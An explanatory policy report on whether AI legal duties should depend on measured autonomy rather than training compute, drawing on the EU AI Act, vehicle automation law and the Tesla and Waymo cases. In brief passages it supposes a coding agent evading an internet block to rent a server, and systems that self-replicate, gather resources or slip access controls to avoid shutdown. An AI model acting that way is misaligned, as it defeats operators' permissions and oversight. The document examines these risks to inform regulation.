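# Attaching legal duties to measured AI autonomy instead of training compute

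## Why laws count training compute and what an autonomy trigger would change

Most laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) apply to models based on their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take on extra duties once a model's training compute passes a set amount, called a compute threshold. Some lawmakers and researchers would instead base duties on evidence of autonomy, meaning that a system can finish long tasks, copy itself to other computers, or acquire money and computing power without human help. The fact that brings a duty into force, whether a count of operations or a test result, is the duty's trigger.

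### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works out the correction. This gives the usual estimate:

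training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, training Llama in a week would take about 190,000 A100s.

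The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. State laws on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models), including California's, also use 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU threshold but not the US one.

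The rule covers only the main training run, called pre-training. Developers then refine the model in post-training, and it matters legally whether that computation counts. A recital of the EU Act includes it, along with the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler preferred to count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%, but that reason has weakened. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training until around September 2024, when new methods for training "reasoning" models made post-training worth scaling up. One estimate cited there is that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, a pace that could not last much beyond a year.

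### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. A developer can calculate training compute easily, and can estimate it before training starts because a run that costs millions of dollars needs a budget. A regulator can therefore require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. Cloud companies could check the figure without seeing the model's design. Training compute also rises with cost. At an optimistic rental price for chips, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold spares small firms and university laboratories.

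Compute thresholds also discourage evasion, because training with less compute produces a weaker model if the algorithm stays the same. A developer who wants to stay under a limit on a benchmark score may be able to lower the score while leaving the model's real abilities almost unchanged. This difference favours compute over any trigger based on tests, including tests of autonomy.

The link from compute to danger is looser. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these correlations is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They conclude that it should serve as an initial filter. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards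 were legally required. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reports that Pistillo and co-authors take a similar view, treating thresholds as a practical device that needs to be combined with capability tests and monitoring after release.

A filter has to be judged against other ways of choosing which models to test. Transformer's late 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would crush start-ups and waste effort on thousands of models that foreseeably pose no risk. The 2025 paper *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that when a threshold only requires registration, setting it badly means some companies do more paperwork than intended, while the government learns more about the field. It concedes that rules restricting deployment need much more careful criteria.

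### The objections in 2026

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number to capture, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another figure. Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. This evidence is weaker than it looks because developers often train small models on far more text, so the gap in compute is narrower than the gap in size. But research since 2024 has given her general claim firmer support.

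Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold for capabilities that some model has already reached. If a worrying capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, the compute needed would fall to a fixed threshold of 10^25 in a little over three years at twofold progress a year, in one year at tenfold, and in about seven months at sixtyfold.

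Nobody can yet say which of these is right. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. A widely cited estimate of a decade's progress is 22,000-fold, but the gain for very small runs could be as little as 20-fold. If that pattern holds at larger scales, people training small models benefit much less than the headline rates imply. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and left out improvements in data and post-training.

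The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81, respectively. A threshold that covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. However, a model could then drop out of the law because someone else had completed a larger training run, even if its own capabilities hadn't changed.

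Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, makes the compute count ambiguous because it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Hooker argues that such gaps in the definition invite manipulation, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that developers may focus on managing the compute figure instead of the risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the jurisdictions it compares all rely on developers' own figures. Cloud companies could verify those figures, as Heim and Koessler describe, but this is not yet done in practice.

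Inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs, poses a harder problem. A reasoning model can work through thousands of intermediate steps, or draft many answers and select one, and it often performs better the more computation its user pays for. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests as a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as raising pre-training compute by 0.7 powers of ten, or about fivefold. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would gain 2.8 powers of ten. It would perform almost like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is above every threshold, even though its own training compute is well below all of them.

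Ord acknowledges that many techniques stop helping long before such multiples, though OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. There is also reason to expect more of the gains to come from inference. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training. Ansari compares the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference.

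Lawmakers could try to add inference compute to the count, but the amount varies with each use. Ord points out that the thresholds were meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it act in steps, raises the same difficulty. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Once someone works out an effective scaffold, others can copy it freely.

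Some of these objections weaken the case for a compute filter more than others. Falling training costs and distillation mostly help later developers catch up, so a threshold can still cover the largest models, where a dangerous capability first appears, even if it misses the smaller models that gain it later. Inference and scaffolds are a bigger problem because they could let a dangerous capability first appear in a model below the threshold. GPT-5 raises the same concern, since OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many tasks, including coding. Epoch AI expected that reversal to be temporary. Still, a compute filter works best when the most capable model is also the one trained with the most compute, and that is not always the case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of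 California's governor, advises against using training compute alone and says it is best used as an easy first screen.

### What an autonomy trigger is

A capability threshold triggers legal duties once a model or system has been shown able to do a specified thing. An autonomy trigger is a capability threshold for acting without human help or supervision. For example, a statute might require an outside security review of any system that completes, in at least half of its attempts, software projects that take a skilled engineer a week. The duty would apply whether the system reached that level through a huge training run, distillation, a clever scaffold or heavy use of inference, because the test measures the combined result.

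Autonomy can be measured only later than training compute, and with less certainty. Bommasani and colleagues observe that evaluation results exist only once a developer has built the model, so a duty concerning the training process cannot easily depend on them. People must also agree on how to measure the capability, and a poor test can miss it. Testers try to bring out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation, but that performance depends on tools and inference compute. Goemans and colleagues therefore describe a move from asking what a model can do at all to asking what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time. Lawmakers writing an autonomy trigger would have to specify those resources, and whether the trigger covers the model alone or the model together with a particular scaffold.

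### Capability, permission and conduct

"Autonomy" can refer to what a system can do, what it is permitted to do, or what it has done, and a law could attach duties to any of these. For example, a coding agent demonstrates a capability if, in a test, it rents a server and installs a working copy of itself there. The company using the agent may give it narrow permissions by blocking its internet access and requiring an employee to approve each command. The agent's conduct is what it actually does in use, and the company might later find in its logs that the agent got around the block and rented a server anyway.

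An AI system can have broad permissions but limited capability, or the reverse. A bank might let a mediocre agent make payments unsupervised. The danger would come from the permission, so a capability test would miss it. A rule based on permissions would not cover a very capable model that its developer keeps locked down, at least until someone stole it or loosened the controls. Measuring capability also requires an experiment, whereas an inspector can read permissions from a system's settings and the operator's procedures.

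A duty triggered by conduct does not require regulators to predict which capability will be dangerous. This is partly why Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful events, which can alert regulators to risks they had not thought to specify. But such a duty applies only after the event, and it depends on someone noticing and reporting what happened. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

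The main candidates for an autonomy trigger are the abilities to complete long tasks, self-replicate and acquire resources. The evaluation group METR measures the first by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the time horizon of leading models on METR's software and research tasks has doubled every four to seven months. A system that can work for longer without help gives its supervisors fewer natural occasions to check it. Self-replication matters because shutting down one copy doesn't stop a system that can start others. Acquiring resources, chiefly money and computing power, would let a system keep running after its operator stopped paying for it. Autonomous replication usually means that a system both obtains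 resources and runs further copies of itself without human help.

Any such trigger can be compared with a compute threshold by asking what fact triggers the duty, who measures it, how reliable the measurement is (including how easily an interested party can shift it), and which models or systems the duty covers. The first two questions have simple answers for a compute threshold. The duty depends on the number of operations used in training, which the developer counts. The count is repeatable if the rules specify what to include, but otherwise there can be disputes over how to treat distillation and synthetic data. The threshold applies to the model, regardless of what scaffold or how much inference a user later adds.

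## Automation levels in road vehicle law

Road vehicle law is the oldest working example of legal duties that change with the degree of automation. A person using cruise control still has all of a driver's duties, while a passenger in a robotaxi has none, and the company that runs the robotaxi takes on duties that an ordinary carmaker doesn't have. Lawmakers have had to decide where between these two cases responsibility should shift away from the driver, and most started from the same six-level scale.

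### The six levels

The scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, first issued the standard in 2014. SAE took most of the levels from a 2013 study by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute on the legal consequences of automation, and added level 5.

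A level depends on who performs the driving task, who takes over if the system fails or reaches its limits, and the conditions for which the maker designed the system. The driving task consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching for and reacting to hazards. The conditions, which SAE calls the "operational design domain", can include road types, speeds, weather, lighting, and geographical boundaries.

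| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who takes over | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Human, while the system either steers or controls speed | Human | Limited |
| 2: partial | System steers and controls speed; human watches for hazards and supervises | Human | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | Human, when the system asks | Limited |
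| 4: high | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full | System | System | Any road and weather a typical human driver could manage |

The most important legal boundary is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 a person must supervise the system constantly, while at level 3 the person can stop watching the road but must respond to a request to take over. At level 4 nobody has to respond. If the car reaches the end of the motorway it was designed for and the passenger is asleep, it brings itself to a safe stop.

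Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that automation levels describe features, not whole vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. One car could offer level 2 assistance on highways, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and level 4 parking.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to the role it intends for the user. One heading in the standard reads "Levels are Assigned, Rather than Measured", and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. Poor performance by the feature or its user doesn't change the level. A level 5 feature that cannot handle a particular road remains level 5, and a user who falls asleep while using a level 3 feature is still responsible for taking over. A prototype designed for level 4 counts as level 4 even while a test driver supervises it.

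A higher level does not imply better technology either. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks reached level 4 decades ago, while a level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather has a much harder job. In effect, the level records how much attention the maker asks of the user, so it is closer to a permission than to a measured capability. US federal guidance accepted this arrangement in 2016. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, manufacturers were to determine their own levels, and the regulator would tell them if it disagreed.

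### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow "highly or fully automated" driving functions, using the highway institute's terms instead of SAE's numbers. The person who switches on such a function still counts as the driver. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals them to or when the conditions for its proper use obviously no longer hold. The manufacturer must declare in the system description that the vehicle meets the statutory requirements, such as the ability to obey traffic rules and warn the driver in time. The car must record when control passes between the driver and the system, so that a court can establish which was in control.

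A second amendment, in 2021, allowed vehicles with no driver, roughly SAE's level 4, within approved operating areas. The Federal Motor Transport Authority licenses the vehicle, and an authority under state law approves the area. A "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. The manufacturer must assess the risk of hacking and offer training to the people who operate the vehicle. Both amendments are still law. They changed the driver's duties, but the vehicle's keeper and insurer remain the first source of compensation after a crash.

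The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a single test instead of levels. A vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the feature can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when nobody is controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The test keeps SAE's criterion of design intent and adds a judgement of capability, which a minister makes for particular locations and circumstances. Because intent is still necessary, a manufacturer whose feature drives very well can stay outside the scheme by requiring the driver to monitor it.

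Each authorisation covers specific features. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that it must state how each feature is switched on and off, where and when the feature meets the test, and whether the vehicle needs a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to take control but is not driving. Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, such as by speeding or running a red light. The immunity doesn't cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so being drunk can still be an offence. After taking back control, the user must again meet the standard of a careful and competent driver.

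An "authorised self-driving entity" becomes responsible for the vehicle's continued compliance. According to SCL's *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act*, this will probably be the company that develops the car or perhaps its software supplier. If the vehicle needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on further duties.

Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. The principles must be written with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government set a target of the second half of 2027 for the full scheme.

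### Approval under the UN rules

Germany, the UK and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority checks a sample vehicle and its approval covers every vehicle built to the same specification. A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe writes the common requirements. Its Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers a level 3 feature that keeps a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. An amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the feature's maximum speed from 60 km/h to 130 km/h. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance, where the human remains responsible for driving. A paper from the Council of the EU listed both regulations among those the forum might amend in June 2026.

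On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The type-approval version is Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Under the new framework, manufacturers must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also have a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A parallel text, also meant for countries outside the type-approval treaty, calls for simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after deployment.

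Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The treaty gives governments six months from formal notification to object to a new regulation, so this one could not take effect before late December. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but regards them as a starting point that will need refinement, not as definitive validation of the technology.

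The new approach depends more than Regulation 157 does on an overall judgement of the evidence. An approval authority can check a speed limit with a single measurement. A safety case can cover far more situations, but the manufacturer assembles it, and the authority needs enough expertise to find what is missing.

### US crash reports

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of getting type approval, and states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. A comprehensive federal framework remained uncertain in mid-2026, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). But one federal duty depends directly on the SAE levels.

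The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025 and expires three years after issue. It defines each level as J3016 does and distinguishes level 2 driver assistance from "automated driving systems" at levels 3 to 5.

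A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if a level 2 system or an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies to any crash after which a vehicle needed towing, and the company must send monthly reports of many minor crashes, including any likely to cause more than $1,000 of damage. If a car dents a parked van, causing $1,500 of damage but no injury, the company must report the crash if a level 4 system was driving, but not if a level 2 system was on. The penalty for failing to report can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

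The stricter criteria reflect the higher level of automation, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. According to the same page, companies sometimes misclassified their systems under earlier versions of the order, reporting level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the data. Driverless fleets usually transmit detailed records, whereas many level 2 cars are privately owned and record less, so the manufacturer may never hear of a crash. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 version of the order for not meaningfully addressing underreporting.

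These gaps make it hard to compare the safety of the two types. The companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so readers cannot calculate crash rates from the published counts. A company with good records and a large fleet may appear less safe than one that learns of fewer crashes.

NHTSA is also working towards tests of driving performance, which SAE levels do not measure. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and ways to measure them. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". NHTSA had planned to begin by asking for public comment in October 2026, so binding standards are still some way off.

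### Tesla's level 2 system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can follow a route through city streets, change lanes, stop at traffic lights and react to other road users. Tesla classes it as level 2 because the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment. California requires permits only for testing or deploying systems at level 3 and above, so Tesla doesn't need one for its customers to use the system. In 2020, Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its city-driving feature would still be level 2 on final release.

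J3016 on its face supports Tesla's classification, since the level depends on the user's intended role and not on how often the user has to intervene. There is also a good safety reason for this. Calling the system level 3 because it usually performs well would imply that drivers could look away, even though Tesla hasn't designed it to work without their supervision.

Tesla has also promoted the technology for years as a step towards cars that drive themselves. SAE's rule on prototypes, which NHTSA's order follows, classifies a system by what it is meant to become. Tesla's system should therefore count as level 4 if customers are in effect supervising an unfinished level 4 system, and as level 2 if they are using a finished driver-assistance product. The car could behave identically in both cases, so observing it on the road would not settle which level applies. The manufacturer has the best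 evidence of its own intent, but it benefits from the lower classification, which carries fewer reporting duties and requires no permit in California.

In 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in its marketing. An administrative judge agreed in 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV accepted the finding that December but gave Tesla time to comply. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension. Tesla had already made "Full Self-Driving" clearer by adding the word "Supervised".

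The case made the product's name match its automation level more closely, but still let Tesla decide the level. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* notes that the UK law also restricts names, reserving certain marketing terms for authorised automated vehicles. Neither approach tests whether drivers actually supervise a system that seldom requires them to intervene.

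A vehicle's physical design can limit disputes over who is driving, because someone riding in a car without pedals or a steering wheel cannot plausibly be its supervising driver. Tesla has said it aims to deploy its Cybercab robotaxi without traditional human controls, and in June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles, as Claims Journal reports.

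### Waymo's freeway restriction

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs level 4 cars with no one at the wheel. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred them from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) describes the incidents behind the decision: three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo pointed out that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

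Waymo had suspended freeway driving and recalled thousands of vehicles earlier in the year after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The DMV concluded that the problem had recurred despite corrective action. It added the restriction to Waymo's permits for commercial deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the issues.

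The DMV withdrew permission only for the conditions in which the system had failed, and Waymo's permits remained valid on city streets. Waymo then voluntarily paused freeway driving elsewhere. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars' SAE level stayed the same throughout.

The DMV acted in response to conduct, before anyone was hurt. NHTSA's crash-reporting order would not have revealed the Highway 101 incidents, because it defines a crash as a physical impact and there was none. Failures of this kind are unusually visible because they happen on public roads. A driver filmed the other incident, and the video spread on social media.

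### What could transfer to general-purpose AI

The most useful idea to borrow is that duties move from the user to the maker when the maker tells the user to stop supervising. A programmer who approves each command of a coding agent resembles a level 2 driver. If the agent's developer sells it to run unattended overnight, the developer could take on duties like those of the UK's authorised self-driving entity, including a duty to keep showing that the agent is safe to leave alone. Researchers have proposed similar autonomy levels for AI agents.

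Permission based on operating conditions could also be applied to AI agents. A regulator or operator could allow an agent to edit files on a closed network but not to make payments or rent servers, and could later withdraw one permission without banning the agent. As with Waymo, this requires a record of where a failure occurred and a way to enforce the restriction.

But driving is a bounded task. J3016 covers operating a vehicle in traffic and excludes decisions about where and when to travel. An AI agent asked to raise a company's sales may choose its own intermediate goals, open accounts and write new software. Driving also has a widely accepted human standard, with licences, traffic rules and a long record of crashes, while no comparable standard covers everything a general-purpose model can do.

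Operating conditions are also easier to define for a road vehicle than for an AI agent. A manufacturer can limit a feature to dry motorways below a certain speed, and under J3016, level 3 and 4 features are supposed to prevent their own use outside such limits. An agent working online encounters websites and programs that its developer has never seen, and may gain access to more of them as it works. Limiting the conditions it works in depends on access controls, which a capable agent might get around.

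Type approval assumes that all copies of the approved product are much the same. Carmakers do update their software, but a regulator that approved a general-purpose model would still know little about what it could do with a customer's own scaffold or extra inference compute. Once a developer has released a model for download, no authority can restrict every copy by amending the developer's permit.

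Vehicle automation levels fit AI least well in their reliance on the maker's intent. Relying on intent works reasonably well for cars because a manufacturer sells a driving feature for a stated purpose and tells the user what to do while it is on. The developer of a general-purpose model may have no single purpose for it. An autonomy trigger also has to cover abilities the developer never wanted, such as the model's ability to copy itself to other computers, and a declaration of design intent cannot replace a test for those.

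## How the EU AI Act designates models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission impose extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose model based on the model's capabilities, even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may consider the model's autonomy, among other factors. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power, so in practice compute still determines which developers have the extra duties.

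### Which models the law covers

A model must first count as "general-purpose", meaning it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative criterion that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech meets this criterion but is not general-purpose. A model that misses the criterion still qualifies if it turns out to be broadly capable.

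Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", assessed with suitable technical methods such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but the company that puts it on the market (the "provider") can contest this.

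The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh criticise this definition in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), because harms such as large-scale manipulation can come from many models, not only the leading ones. The same objection applies to autonomy. A model that can copy itself to new servers is just as hard to shut down after a rival releases a better one, but it may no longer match the most advanced models.

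The Act's drafters expected other measures to be used alongside compute. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes training compute as one approximation of capability and calls for benchmarks to supplement it. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under powers the Act grants.

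### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The deadline can therefore fall before training ends, because a company that has booked enough chips for a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP already knows that the model will cross the threshold. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the guidelines explicitly allow notification before training is complete.

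Read literally, the notification duty also covers a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if it has high-impact capabilities. Developers can add up their training compute to find out whether they must notify, but the Commission has not set a benchmark score that would show a smaller model has these capabilities. The developer of an unusually autonomous small model therefore has no score to compare its results with.

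The provider may argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has the burden of proof, and the model stays in the category if the arguments are not well enough substantiated. For example, a company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and finds it much weaker than the leading ones could submit test results showing, among other things, that the model fails at long tasks without help. Evidence about autonomy can therefore help a company avoid the duties as well as bring it under them, and a company trying to avoid them benefits from a low score.

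### The autonomy criterion in Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk when the compute presumption does not cover it. It may start the process on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act. If the Commission considers designation, it must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

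| Criterion | What the Commission considers | Figure given in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | None |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | None |
| (c) | Training compute, or estimates of training cost, time or energy use | None |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | None |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and tools | None |
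| (f) | Impact on the EU market through reach | Presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | None |

Criterion (e) of Annex XIII covers the model's benchmark results and evaluations, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". The annex doesn't define levels of autonomy, so a regulator would have to decide for itself whether an agent that works alone for an hour has a low or a high level. SAE's standard for road vehicles, by contrast, defines six levels of driving automation, so the meaning of level 3 is clear even though manufacturers assign the levels.

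The annex also doesn't specify a test for autonomy. The Commission could measure the length of tasks a model completes, how often it succeeds in renting a server and installing itself there, or how often it asks a person for help, and these measures could rank models differently. The annex doesn't give autonomy a weight against the other criteria or set a cut-off above which designation follows. Under criterion (f), by contrast, a company can count its business users and see whether it has reached 10,000.

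The annex's reference to tools is also hard to apply. Access to tools is partly a permission that the operator can quickly change, and it often depends more on the scaffold than on the model. The same model might have no tools in one product and a web browser, a payment card and a command line in another. The annex does not specify which product the Commission should consider.

This vagueness has some advantages. Because Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", the Commission can consider a new scaffold or heavy use of inference without waiting for an amendment, and a developer can't avoid duties by staying just under a published limit. The disadvantage is that no level of autonomy triggers duties by itself. Duties depend on a decision that developers cannot predict and that the Commission must justify for each model. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines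 on General Purpose AI Obligations*, the 2025 guidelines offer helpful indications but no exhaustive list or method for determining systemic risk.

Article 52 allows the Commission to fill the gap with a delegated act specifying the criteria. However, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that an internal document from early 2026 listed the designation criteria among the rules the Commission had de-prioritised.

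### A model below the threshold that works for a day

Suppose a company trains a language model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold. This is usually estimated to be enough compute to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 8.3 trillion tokens. Outside testers give the model a scaffold with a web browser and a command line. The model completes, without human help, half of a set of software tasks that each take a skilled engineer a day. The company has 2,000 registered business users in the EU.

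The Commission would have good reason to check the compute figure first, because it includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. If the company had used another 6 × 10^24 FLOP to generate training text with a larger model of its own, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption would apply without any need to argue about autonomy.

If the total is below the threshold, the Commission has to make its own case. It could easily show that the model is general-purpose, because the model generates text and its training compute is 50 times the indicative figure. It might have learned of the test results from a publication, an alert from the scientific panel or a complaint. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has opened channels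 for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models.

The most persuasive evidence would probably come from testing the company's model against several leading models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, using the same tasks, scaffold and inference budget. If it completed about as many tasks as they did, the Commission could argue that its capabilities were equivalent without needing a fixed cut-off in hours, which the annex lacks. The model's use of tools would support the case under criterion (e), but its 2,000 business users would add little because that is far below the number that creates a presumption of high impact.

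The company could reply that matching the leading models on software tasks doesn't show that its model matches them in science, persuasion or planning. It could also argue that the testers may have used a scaffold it doesn't sell, and that a model that fails half the time may need a supervisor in practice. The annex assigns no weights to its criteria, so neither side could prove from the text how much any of these points should count.

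If the Commission designated the model, the company could request reassessment after six months at the earliest. Its request would need to give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that had arisen since the decision. If the Commission then upheld the designation, the company would have to wait six months from that second decision before asking again. It could also challenge the designation in the EU courts.

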